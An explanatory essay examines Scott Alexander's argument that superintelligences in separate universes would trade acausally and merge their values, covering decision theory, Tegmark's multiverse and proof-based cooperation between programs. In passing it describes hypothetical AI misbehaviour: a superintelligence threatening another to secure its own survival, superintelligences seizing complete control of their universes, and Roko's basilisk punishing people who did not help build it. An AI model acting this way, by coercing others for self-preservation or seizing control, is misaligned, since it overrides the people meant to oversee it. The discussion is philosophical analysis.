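# Scott Alexander's "The Hour I First Believed": acausal trade, values handshakes and the moral law

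## What the post argues

*The Hour I First Believed* (2018) is an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who at the time wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He argues that immensely capable minds in separate universes, with no way of reaching one another, would still strike a bargain and merge their goals, forming a single being with most of the attributes that theologians give to God. He draws on metaphysics and on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Alexander presented the result half as a joke, but readers have still argued with it seriously, including in the 332 responses under the post and in Curtis Heinen's *Universes Out of Sync* (2022), a critique in an undergraduate philosophy journal.

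Alexander opens by noting that the essay's publication date, 1 April 2018, fell during Passover. He cites a Jewish tradition that laypeople should speculate about God only at Passover, when God is nearer and they might make progress, and an atheist tradition that they should do so only on April Fools' Day, when they can claim to be kidding. Since the date satisfies both, he goes ahead. A content note above this joke warns of "creepy basilisk-adjacent metaphysics" and says that reading on may increase God's ability to blackmail the reader. The basilisk is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it. The note also thanks "Buck S" for some of the conversations behind the idea.

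### The ingredients

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human, and in Alexander's story it also controls its whole universe. Its goals are described by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it acts to make that number as high as possible. For example, a machine that cares only about paperclips has a utility function that counts paperclips.

Alexander starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle about cooperation. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither can talk to the other. With illustrative payoffs, where more is better:

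| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gains by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Alexander builds his argument from five ideas. Acausal trade is a bargain between agents who cannot communicate, each doing its part because it can work out what the other will do. In a values handshake, agents go further and replace their separate goals with one shared blend. Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle in which someone asks you to pay because paying would have earned you a reward had a coin landed the other way. Simulation capture, Alexander's name for an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong, means moving most of a person's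 experience into simulated copies that someone else controls. The Tegmarkian multiverse consists of all the universes that exist if every coherent mathematical structure does, with simpler ones existing "more". Issa Rice, who goes through the post line by line in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, finds these explanations basically accurate for their length but starts to have doubts where Alexander combines the ideas.

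### The argument, step by step

Alexander writes it as continuous prose, but it breaks up naturally.

1. Every universe that corresponds to a coherent mathematical object exists, and the simpler ones exist more.
2. In each universe life arises, develops technology and eventually builds a superintelligence, which takes complete control.
3. These rulers cannot affect one another's universes. They can, however, deduce from first principles which universes exist and what happens inside them, beginning with the simplest.
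4. Where two of them have something to offer, they trade acausally. Suppose A wants to protect sentient beings and B wants paperclips. B leaves a small civilisation in its own universe alone, and in exchange A makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star in its own.
5. Merging is cheaper than working out every such trade separately. So each superintelligence estimates what others there are, calculates how they would all negotiate, and replaces its values with a set based on the average.
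6. Joining beats staying out even for a purely selfish agent, so every sane superintelligence joins. The members now pursue one goal, and Alexander regards them as one agent, the superentity.
7. The pact could give weak members less say. But a strong member may reason, as in the counterfactual mugging, that it might have been the weak one, and Alexander takes this to lead to a pact in which all count alike.
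8. The pact then maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join. That "is just the moral law", he writes, at least for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, and probably also for contractarians, who ground morality in what people would agree to.
9. The superentity cares about mortals, including those in universes it does not rule, and it may reward them after death by continuing their lives in simulation.

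Alexander gives several reasons for the superentity's concern for mortals in step 9. Mortal species with altruistic values built some of its members, so the average of the members' values already includes altruism. A species that is still mortal may one day build a member, which may agree to join only if the superentity treated its creators kindly in the past. Mortals may also get a provisional membership, doing the superentity's will where it cannot act and receiving help in return where it can.

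Alexander gives no argument for step 2, and "each universe" cannot be meant literally, since many mathematical objects contain no life. Heinen weakens it to "many universes" when summarizing the argument. Rice objects that several competing AIs might share a universe, with none in full control. The argument can survive the weaker wording, because a pact among very many superintelligences would still be astonishing, but the superentity's reach would have a gap wherever a universe has no ruler or several quarrelling ones.

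Alexander ends with three conclusions. First, there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and logically necessary entity, identical to the moral law. Second, it watches everything on Earth and is especially interested in whether humans behave well and obey its rules. Third, it may be able to reward the obedient after they die and "disincentivize" the rest. "All-powerful" is an exaggeration by his own account, since he has just conceded that the superentity has no direct power in any universe where no member of the pact is in charge.

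The post's first conclusion describes the entity as "spawning all possible worlds", but Heinen quotes it as "spanning" them. Alexander must have meant "spanning", because he writes earlier in the post that the superentity "spans all possible universes", and nothing in the argument has it create any. The universes exist because mathematics does, and the superentity arises inside them. The superentity is therefore not a creator, which is a large difference from the God of most theologians.

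Alexander slightly qualifies his conclusions in a parenthesis that follows them. He thinks the reality might be more complex, since people may be unable to tell whether they live in a real universe or in one of the superentity's simulations. Some superintelligence might be running combinations of values in different settings to find out which make good bargaining partners. If so, his kindness to a beggar might persuade millions of distant intelligences that are somehow like beggars to be friendlier to values like his. He ends by saying, "I still need to think this part through more."

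### Tegmark's multiverse

Step 1 comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) quotes his postulate that "all structures that exist mathematically also exist physically". In a review of Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it as the claim that physical and mathematical existence are the same thing, so the physical world is a mathematical structure, just as the dodecahedron is.

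Alexander returned to the hypothesis, without the jokes about dates, in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, published on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, in early 2025. His example there is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Life can carry out any computation, so if a computer can be conscious, some starting pattern in Life contains a conscious being. If a supercomputer runs that pattern, the being has experiences. As Alexander explains it, Tegmark claims that the being has them even if nobody ever runs the pattern.

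This gives the 2018 argument a large supply of universes and also supports two other parts of it. If mathematics could not have been otherwise, then neither could the minds inside it, which is the basis for the phrase "logically necessary". And if a universe consists of starting conditions plus rules, a distant mind could in principle calculate it without ever observing it, which is all that step 3 requires.

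The argument needs to add a weighting by simplicity to the bare postulate, because nobody can draw at random from infinitely many universes with equal chances. A reader called elliotglazer shows why in Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*. Suppose you could draw two positive whole numbers, with every number equally likely each time. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers lie below it and infinitely many above, so you should be certain that the second is greater. But if you look at the second number first, you should be just as certain that the first is greater. You avoid this contradiction if you rank the universes from simplest to most complex and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A random number between 0 and 1 then selects a universe. For example, 0.641 falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so it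 selects the second.

The pact needs weights for the same reason. An infinite list of members has no average until each has a definite share. If the ruler of the universe ranked *n* has utility function Uₙ, the pact can maximise the sum of Uₙ/2ⁿ, which is finite as long as all the utilities stay within a common bound. Kokotajlo, a commenter under *The Hour I First Believed*, made the related ethical point that it makes no sense to care equally about everyone in the multiverse without a measure of how prevalent different kinds of people are. The "total utility" of step 8 must therefore be a weighted total, in which beings in simple universes count for more. Simple universes need the extra weight because there are far more ways for a universe to be complex, so Heinen is wrong to write that there would be more simple universes than complex ones.

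The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog calls the weighting an epicycle, an ad hoc patch on a theory that would otherwise place us in some very complicated world. He also thinks it fails. He imagines infinitely many galaxies, each with ten billion people who see the world correctly and one who is deceived. The two groups are infinities of the same size, and you could move people around so that most people in every galaxy were deceived. You therefore can't conclude that you are probably not deceived just because deceived people are rare in each galaxy, and you have no reason to expect that the world won't turn to jelly in a second.

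Alexander answers that this proves too much. By the same reasoning, your chance of being the richest person in your world would be one in two, or undefined, and likewise for the tallest or the ugliest. At even odds, holding none of ten such titles would be roughly a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, yet most people hold none. Anyone who believes in infinitely many observers, as Bentham's Bulldog does, therefore needs some unequal weighting too. That seems right, but it doesn't establish which weighting to use. Any set of weights with a finite sum would restore the probabilities, and a commenter called EigenCat asked why the weighting should be by simplicity.

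The meaning of simplicity is also unclear. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a thing. That length depends on the programming language. Alexander points out that a perverse language could use the single bit "1" to stand for the entire Harry Potter universe, which would then be the simplest thing there is. He admits that nobody has quite solved this, and calls it the only hole in the theory. It would be a problem for the pact, because different languages give different weights and therefore different average values.

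Other objections are to the hypothesis itself. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues that if all possible universes exist, most observers are Boltzmann brains, which form when particles in a disordered universe happen to fall into the arrangement of a working brain. They would outnumber evolved observers because universes fit for ordinary life are so rare. Their experiences would mostly be jumbled, but ours are orderly, which counts against the hypothesis.

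Alexander replies with an estimate, which he found unsourced on Wikipedia, that our universe produces one Boltzmann brain every 10^500 years. The universe is about 10^10 years old, so the chance of one so far is about 1 in 10^490. If an inhabited universe produces 10^10 ordinary observers, it would take about 10^500 universe-lifetimes to produce as many Boltzmann brains. The most-cited figure for fine-tuning is that only one universe in 10^229 is fit for life. On those numbers, ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains by a factor of about 10^271. He calls both inputs "extremely made up". A further weakness is that the first describes our own physics, while Climenhaga's brains appear in universes with quite different laws. Alexander also compares only the early, starry phase of each universe. He sets aside the endless dark phase that follows as a paradox that already afflicts a single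 universe. So he has shown only that the objection is unproved. Even if Climenhaga is right, the objection weakens our reasons for believing step 1, not what would follow from it. If all coherent universes existed, superintelligences would exist among them, however badly Boltzmann brains outnumbered them.

A commenter called Xpym objects to the word "exist". Xpym writes that mathematical objects are necessary within a game whose axioms we choose, but that their existence apart from anyone's mind is a separate and much disputed claim. *The Relativity of Existence* similarly complains that the postulate is hard to grasp and seems to lack justification. Alexander grants that this is a strong attack and tries to avoid it by denying any difference between a possible world and an existing one. He illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from repeating one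 short formula, and he thinks it pointless to ask whether the set "really" exists. The illustration makes his view easier to imagine but gives no reason to think it true, and "logically necessary" in the first conclusion depends on its being true.

Heinen worries about consciousness, which Tegmark must treat as mathematical like everything else, although no one understands what it is. Alexander told a different critic that Tegmark's hypothesis doesn't need consciousness, since unconscious robots could exchange the same observations about their universe. That reply may be enough for the pact, whose members need only calculate and act, but it isn't enough for step 9, where the promise to mortals is that their experience will continue in a copy.

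### How seriously to take it

Rice thinks Alexander used the April Fools' Day date to give himself "plausible deniability", but treats every line as sincere. An early commenter, Anonymous, called the move from the pact to the moral law the fake part of the argument, "intentionally, maybe", given the date. Another, ADifferentAnonymous, agreed and said the day gave readers a chance to see Alexander smooth over a gap he would normally attack directly.

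Alexander's later comments leave it unclear how seriously he meant the argument. Under the post, he promised to prove next April that there is an omniscient space Dawkins. But in the same thread he defended the premise about copied minds in earnest, arguing that only patterns of information can be conscious, so the same pattern in two places is one consciousness. Seven years later he defended Tegmark's multiverse as a serious possibility, this time to show that the order of the world does not require a God. In the follow-up to that essay, he called the argument for God from moral knowledge "ridiculous" because it presupposes that morality exists objectively, beyond the evolutionary history of our belief in it. That is hard to reconcile with the post's entity identical to the moral law, though he may have changed his mind since 2018.

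Alexander probably thought the machinery was interesting and possibly sound, and took the final step to God in the spirit of the holiday. Rice reaches a similar view, finding it plausible that most superintelligences would come to follow one dominant "universal law", but expecting that law to look mostly alien to us. It remains in dispute whether superintelligences that can never meet would form a single pact, and whether humans should recognise such a pact as the moral law.

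## The case for trade without contact and merged values

### Superrational players

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that sufficiently rational players would cooperate anyway. Hofstadter, an AI researcher with a column in *Scientific American*, had tried the game on twenty friends in 1983. They could not consult one another, and each sent him a single letter, C or D, which was their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were those in the table above, in dollars, so each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

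Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter thought his game was similar. If reason alone settles what to play, all twenty players must choose the same letter. Then the only possible outcomes are all C, which pays each player $57, and all D, which pays each $19, so C is better. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

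Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators weren't following Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who lost a night's sleep over the decision, defected because he reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect theirs. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. The result shows that being clever isn't enough to make people converge on cooperation, but it doesn't refute Hofstadter, who was describing ideal reasoners.

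Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, developed a similar intuition into timeless decision theory. An agent who follows it chooses as if deciding the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. If your opponent runs the same computation, choosing to cooperate ensures that you both do. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, went further in 2009 with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, that does best on average across all the worlds it thought possible at the outset. It then follows that policy whatever it later learns.

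These theories have a gap in how the agent compares its options. The agent must ask what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 507 divided by 13 were 49. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a successor theory, don't explain how to calculate the probabilities on such a supposition, and that they list this as their main open question.

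Alexander avoids much of this by replacing similarity with simulation. In *The Hour I First Believed*, each of two prisoners has a supercomputer that runs a perfect copy of the other's brain. You look at your copy and find that your opponent plans to defect, and your opponent finds the same about you. So you think of an offer: we both cooperate, and if you accept, think that you accept. Your opponent's copy of you has that thought too, which delivers the offer. Your own copy of your opponent then shows you the answer. If it is yes, both of you can cooperate without any need for trust. (There is a threat of infinite regress here, since each simulated brain is itself consulting a simulation, and some theorists prefer agents who prove things about each other's programs.)

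Betraying your opponent at the last moment wouldn't work, because a good enough simulation would include the betrayal and your opponent would defect as well. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Acausal Trade* makes this argument and also relaxes Alexander's conditions. The traders need not be alike, and neither has to be certain that the other exists. Each can estimate how probable a given kind of partner is and scale its favours to match.

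### Cooperation by correlation

Perfect simulation is a demanding requirement. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that agents can cooperate without it if they think in similar ways. In his version of Hofstadter's game, a player who cooperates gives each of the nineteen others $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

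Suppose your decision is some evidence of what the others will decide. Cooperating costs you $5, so it pays if it raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than 2.5, which means raising each player's probability of cooperating by about 13 percentage points. With two million players and the same payoffs, a rise of just over one in a million would be enough. The argument therefore works far better for a multiverse than for a small group. Oesterheld also thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide.

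In his example of how this would work between universes, you care only about reducing suffering, and little of it remains where you live. You could do 1 more unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and science. Somewhere an agent who values art faces the reverse choice, in a world full of neglected suffering. If the two of you think alike, your decision to help is evidence that she will help too. You may even have reason to help agents who could never help you, because doing so makes it more likely that others in a similar position are helping you.

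Many philosophers would object that a choice can be evidence about something without influencing it. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take just that box and leave a smaller prize behind. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both the box and the smaller prize, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% would take only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

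Oesterheld's best answer is the case of exact copies. If the other nineteen players are copies of you in identical circumstances, you cannot defect while they cooperate, and it seems perverse to defect in the hope that you can. Even a causal decision theorist who learned today that someone would make the copies tonight would want to commit to cooperating, because the commitment would cause all the copies to cooperate. But Oesterheld concedes that this argument for committing does not extend to distant universes, because the minds there are not copies of anyone's future self. An agent that joins the pact for its benefits in other universes has to accept that correlation alone can be a reason to act.

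Cooperation based on correlation can also break down when players learn what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads your postcard and reliably tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your choice is then no longer evidence about what they will do, so you defect. Everyone else hears a similar forecast and defects too. Alexander's superintelligences could easily end up in the same position, since they calculate in detail what happens in other universes. They would need a reason to keep cooperating after what they learn removes the original incentive.

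### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a puzzle about this situation, in which a being called Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000. Alexander retells it with God in Omega's place and different amounts. God, whose predictions are always right, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 after heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks you for the $5.

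Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After the toss, paying just costs you $5. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory says to refuse, and so does evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. The timeless theory gives no clear answer. An updateless agent pays, because it is still following the policy that was best before the toss.

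Alexander argues that if you were designing an AI, you would want it to pay, since you don't know how the coin will land. You have the same reason to make yourself into someone who pays. The case is stronger in a symmetric variant, where God asks for $5 however the coin lands, and then gives you $1,000,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $999,995 richer, and people who refuse always get nothing. This variant is much closer to trade, where each side gives something up in its own universe and gains from what the other does elsewhere.

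A commenter called Caspian objected to Nesov's puzzle by inventing No-mega, an equally reliable being who rewards only people who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega is as likely as Omega, paying is a bad policy. With Alexander's stakes, payers can expect about $250,000 and refusers $500,000, because No-mega doesn't toss a coin first.

Other commenters replied that for every No-mega there could be a being who rewards would-be payers, so the two cancel out and leave only the mugger who has actually turned up. An updateless agent can't fully use this reply, because it doesn't let the mugger's arrival change the weights it gives to possible worlds. It has to consider how probable each being was to begin with. On Alexander's figures, paying is the better policy as long as No-mega has less than about a third of their combined probability.

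The objection is weaker against the pact than against the puzzle. A trading partner benefits when others cooperate, so it has a motive to reward cooperation. An agent that rewards refusal spends resources and gets nothing unless it has some unusual goal, so such agents should be rarer.

### Merging paperclips and thumbtacks

Alexander explains values handshakes through an example of two superintelligences in the same universe. Humans have built one whose goal is to make paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have built one whose goal is to make thumbtacks. If they fought, the paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning. But war wastes resources and leaves the winner exposed to third parties, and a desperate loser might destroy the universe. Both may also be able to predict the winner, which would make fighting pointless. So they replace themselves with a single successor that pursues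 paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what they gain. Suppose there are 50 units of resource X, each of which can make 2 clips or 1 tack, and 50 units of resource Y, each of which can make 1 clip or 2 tacks. War would destroy a fifth of each resource, so the winner could make 120 of its product.

| | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 72 | 48 |
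| Peace, each resource divided 60:40 | 90 | 60 |
| Merger | 100 | 100 |

The merged agent does best because it makes clips from all of X and tacks from all of Y. But ordinary trade could achieve something similar. If the two divided the resources and then swapped 20 units of X for 20 of Y, they would make 110 clips and 80 tacks. That also wastes nothing, and the paperclip maker would prefer it. Merging still saves them from bargaining over each exchange and lets them deal with any third party as one agent.

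Merging values this way can fail if the resources are all alike. Suppose there are 100 units, each good for one clip or one tack. A merged agent that maximises 0.6 × clips + 0.4 × tacks gets 0.6 from every clip and only 0.4 from every tack, so it makes 100 clips and no tacks. The thumbtack maker would have expected 32 tacks from the war, so it would refuse to merge. Averaging two sets of values therefore doesn't guarantee each side its share.

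The formula clips^0.6 × tacks^0.4 does give each side its share, since it is highest at 60 clips and 40 tacks. It is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, and because it multiplies the two amounts, it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. The unweighted solution multiplies each side's gains over what it would get without a deal. If the alternative to a deal is the war, with 48 expected clips and 32 expected tacks, the result is 58 clips and 42 tacks. In the example with two resources, both versions choose 100 of each.

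Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, named after the economist John Harsanyi, might seem to settle the matter in favour of averaging. Suppose that each member maximises the expected value of some utility function and that the merged agent does so too. Suppose also that whenever every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, the merged agent does as well. Then the merged agent must be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utility functions,

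U = λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld points out that it even allows you to give yourself all the weight. Giving everyone equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because multiplying someone's utility function by 100 leaves their behaviour unchanged but gives them a hundred times the influence on the sum. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give every member the same expected gain from the compromise, though he admits there are several ways to measure that gain.

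The theorem also counts against an agent that keeps using the Nash formula for every decision. Both original agents would prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of 110 clips and a 40% chance of 110 tacks to a certain 60 clips and 40 tacks, because the gamble yields an expected 66 clips and 44 tacks. The formula, however, values the gamble at zero because every outcome lacks either clips or tacks. But no weighted sum picks out the 60:40 split when all resources are alike. With equal weights the merged agent is indifferent between all the splits, and with any other weights it makes only clips or only tacks. The two agents would probably do best to bargain once over the terms and then bind their successor to a plan that carries them out.

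Some agents have little to gain from compromise. *Gains from trade through compromise* describes a hypothetical conflict between people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of total victory, worth 100 to the winner, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise might give each side 60, because some ways of reducing suffering do little harm to what deep ecologists value. In general, a compromise beats an even gamble when the graph of what the two sides can jointly achieve bulges outward. The graph does so in the example with X and Y, but it is a straight line when the resources are identical, so the only gain then comes from avoiding the damage of war.

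Superintelligences in separate universes can't fight, so the prospect of war gives them no reason to cooperate, but they can still gain from differences in resources. Suppose the paperclip maker rules a universe with 50 units of Y, and the thumbtack maker rules one with 50 units of X. Left alone, they make 50 clips and 50 tacks. If each makes the other's product, there are 100 of each. If only the thumbtack maker cooperates, there are 150 clips and no tacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pact needs superrationality or something like it. Its members must also care what happens outside their own universes, because a machine that wants paperclips only in its own universe gains nothing by joining.

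Real members would also have to estimate who the others were and what they had to offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), whose title uses a later name for Oesterheld's idea, models this problem as a bargain between agents who must choose a compromise while uncertain about one another's values and circumstances.

### Earlier versions of the pact

Alexander had already used the phrase "values handshake" in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story he first published about five years earlier. A newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak works out that it is almost certainly not the first in its universe and that an older one could destroy it. It simulates this older brother and threatens it with superweapons to negotiate its own surrender. The older brother replies that it is frightened as well. When it first woke, it couldn't know that it was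 the oldest, so it too began by negotiating its surrender. They agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values, either by averaging the two sets or by leaving the weaker one its own territory. They also agree to spare any species that might one day build a superintelligence, which in the story explains why humans have never seen aliens.

The commenter Loquat objected that an AI thinking about this bargain already exists, so it has no reason to honour a promise that could only have mattered before it existed. The same reasoning would justify refusing to pay God after the coin has landed, and an updateless agent would answer it in the same way. Another commenter, aphyer, pointed out that the story assumes diminishing returns. A machine that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips to a guarantee of half that many.

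The universal version is even older. Rice quotes Wei Dai's June 2009 remark on LessWrong, from a discussion that followed from Nesov's puzzle. If possible worlds can trade, Wei Dai asked, shouldn't all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents across them "adopt a single set of preferences" as a compromise? He added that these preferences might not amount to expected utility maximisation, in which case Harsanyi's theorem would not cover them.

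Nesov agreed that the conclusion followed. He suggested that a paperclip maximiser that had wiped out humanity might later restore it, as its side of a bargain with the friendly AI that humans could have built instead. A commenter called orthonormal doubted this, because human values are such a small and complicated subset of all possible preferences. Nesov answered that the bargain depends on how likely it was that someone would build an AI with those preferences, and whether that AI would have returned the favour.

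Wei Dai then asked what rule would combine all these agents' probabilities, preferences and resources into one compromise, and whether the rule had to be obvious enough for everyone to settle on it without discussion. Nesov proposed that each agent's weight in the compromise should reflect how much control it has over the world, and that the global agreement should be better for its members than any agreement among only some of them. He later disagreed with part of what he had written in 2009, and claimed only that there is probably some morally relevant acausal interaction between agents who each pursue their own goals.

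## Would one universal pact form?

### Simulators that simulate each other

Alexander's two prisoners each consult a perfect simulation of the other. Peter Gerdes, in a comment on *The Hour I First Believed*, showed that such a pair can't always exist. Suppose A intends to do the opposite of whatever the simulation shows B doing, and B intends to do the same as A. If A cooperates, the simulation must have shown B defecting. So B defects, and since B copies A, A must be defecting too, which is a contradiction. If A defects, the simulation must have shown B cooperating, so A must be cooperating, which is also a contradiction. Neither intention is strange in itself, so Gerdes concluded that assuming perfect simulation rules out some kinds of player.

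Another commenter, Yaleocon, pointed to a regress behind the contradiction. A's computer has to model B together with B's computer, which is modelling A's computer, so A's computer has to model itself. RavenclawPrefect suggested simulating only B's brain and letting it talk to the real A, while the same conversation goes on in the other room. That stops the regress, but as beleester replied, A learns from the conversation only what B promises, and Alexander's prisoners are supposed to cooperate without having to trust each other.

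One way to end the regress is to make each player a program that cooperates outright 5% of the time, at random, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. A runs B, which runs A, and so on, in a chain that is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this strategy only 5% of the time. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that supporters think this approach is more robust than the main alternative, which uses proof instead of simulation.

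### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which can read its opponent's source code. FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

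When FairBot meets another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem settles which one happens. By this theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic", then it proves P. The axioms therefore support "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences they can already prove. This is surprising because they seem like they should support it for any P.

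Let F be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and S the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". Peano Arithmetic can verify each of these steps:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □F → S. Likewise, □S → F.
2. So if F and S are both provable, both are true: (□F and □S) → (F and S).
3. Anyone with a proof of "F and S" has a proof of each part: □(F and S) → (□F and □S).
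4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(F and S) → (F and S).

Step 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "F and S" as P, so Peano Arithmetic proves "F and S". Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.

The theorem has a short proof. By encoding sentences as numbers, you can write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, then □L → P is provable too, and so is □L, because you can verify the proof of L within arithmetic. Together these make P provable, so □L → □P. We assumed □P → P, so □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Therefore □L is true, and so is P.

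Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate. They don't need to be copies, and can even be written in different programming languages. A commenter called youzicha pointed out that using proof also removes Gerdes's contradiction. Suppose A defects if it can prove that B cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose B cooperates if it can prove that A cooperates, and otherwise defects. A proof that A cooperates would make B provably cooperate, and then A would defect, so no such proof exists. B therefore defects. This means A can't prove that B cooperates, so A cooperates, and B fails to match it without any contradiction.

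Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots cooperate if their limit is high enough. Other researchers have since checked such cooperation by computer, but Levine still listed an explicit figure for the limit as an open problem in September 2026. Without one, we can't say which universes have room for the search.

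The result also depends heavily on how the agents make their decisions. A program might instead cooperate unless it can prove that the other defects. This sounds more trusting than FairBot, but if two such programs play each other, the same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect. So superintelligences that were good at logic would cooperate only if they also made cooperation depend on proof in the right way.

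They would also need each other's source code, which nobody can send between universes. A superintelligence might get it by computing another universe up to the moment when that universe's ruler exists but hasn't yet started to model anyone else. It could then read the ruler's program and use proofs to reason about it. If both rulers did this, neither would have to simulate the other's simulations, but each would still need to compute much of the other's universe.

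### What one universe can know about another

Heinen argues that acausal trade is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. He reasons that a perfect simulation of a universe would have all the qualities of a real universe, and so would be one. Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so a superintelligence couldn't observe its own simulation or use it to trade.

This doesn't follow. Alexander's universes are isolated because no signal passes between them, whereas a host can observe its simulation even if the simulation has the same contents as an isolated universe. Heinen adds that observing the simulation would make the host diverge from its original path. But consulting simulations is part of what the host does, so a partner who models the host correctly will already have allowed for it, and the objection only brings back the regress.

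Heinen's case against imperfect simulation is stronger. A small error at the start would grow until the simulation no longer matched the universe, and nobody could detect the mismatch from outside. Simpler superintelligences would also fall behind in simulating more complex ones. Heinen thinks the members would need to agree to limit their complexity, but they couldn't do so without already being able to trade.

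The lag shouldn't matter because, as several commenters noted, separate universes have no common clock, so a simulation can't run late and only has to finish. Errors also wouldn't build up if a universe had exact starting conditions and fixed rules, and its simulator followed them exactly. But most simulators would need to take shortcuts, and those would have the problem Heinen describes.

But a trader may not need to know a partner's whole history. LessWrong's page on acausal trade suggests that a superintelligence could infer that others exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. It could then reason about what such agents tend to do, much as an insurer can predict the number of accidents without predicting any particular one. Where it had no proof, it could use probabilities. Levine describes a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical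 statements the way a market sets prices, and revises them as proofs come in.

The commenter FreeRangeDaniel pointed out a problem with trading on general knowledge. If B only estimates that 70% of rulers cooperate, A's choice doesn't change that estimate, so A may as well defect. A has a reason to cooperate only if its decision is correlated with those of the agents B has in mind, as in Oesterheld's argument. An unusual ruler whom nobody models separately could keep all its resources and lose nothing.

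Some rulers may also be unable to model others. A commenter, sammy, argued that simple universes couldn't simulate complex ones, so the most complex universes would find no partners. If the ruler of a simple universe can't tell whether another ruler cooperates, it can't make its own cooperation depend on the other's. But by "simple" Alexander means that a universe has short rules, not that it has little computing power. The Game of Life has very short rules, and on an endless grid it can compute anything that a more complex computable universe can.

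Finite resources are a more serious limit. Another commenter, jonm, pointed out that two finite universes can't both contain complete simulations of each other, because each would then contain a simulation of itself and more. You can sometimes avoid simulating a program by proving what it will do, but no method works for every program. A FairBot defects against any agent it can't analyse, so a ruler that wants partners has a reason to make itself easy to analyse.

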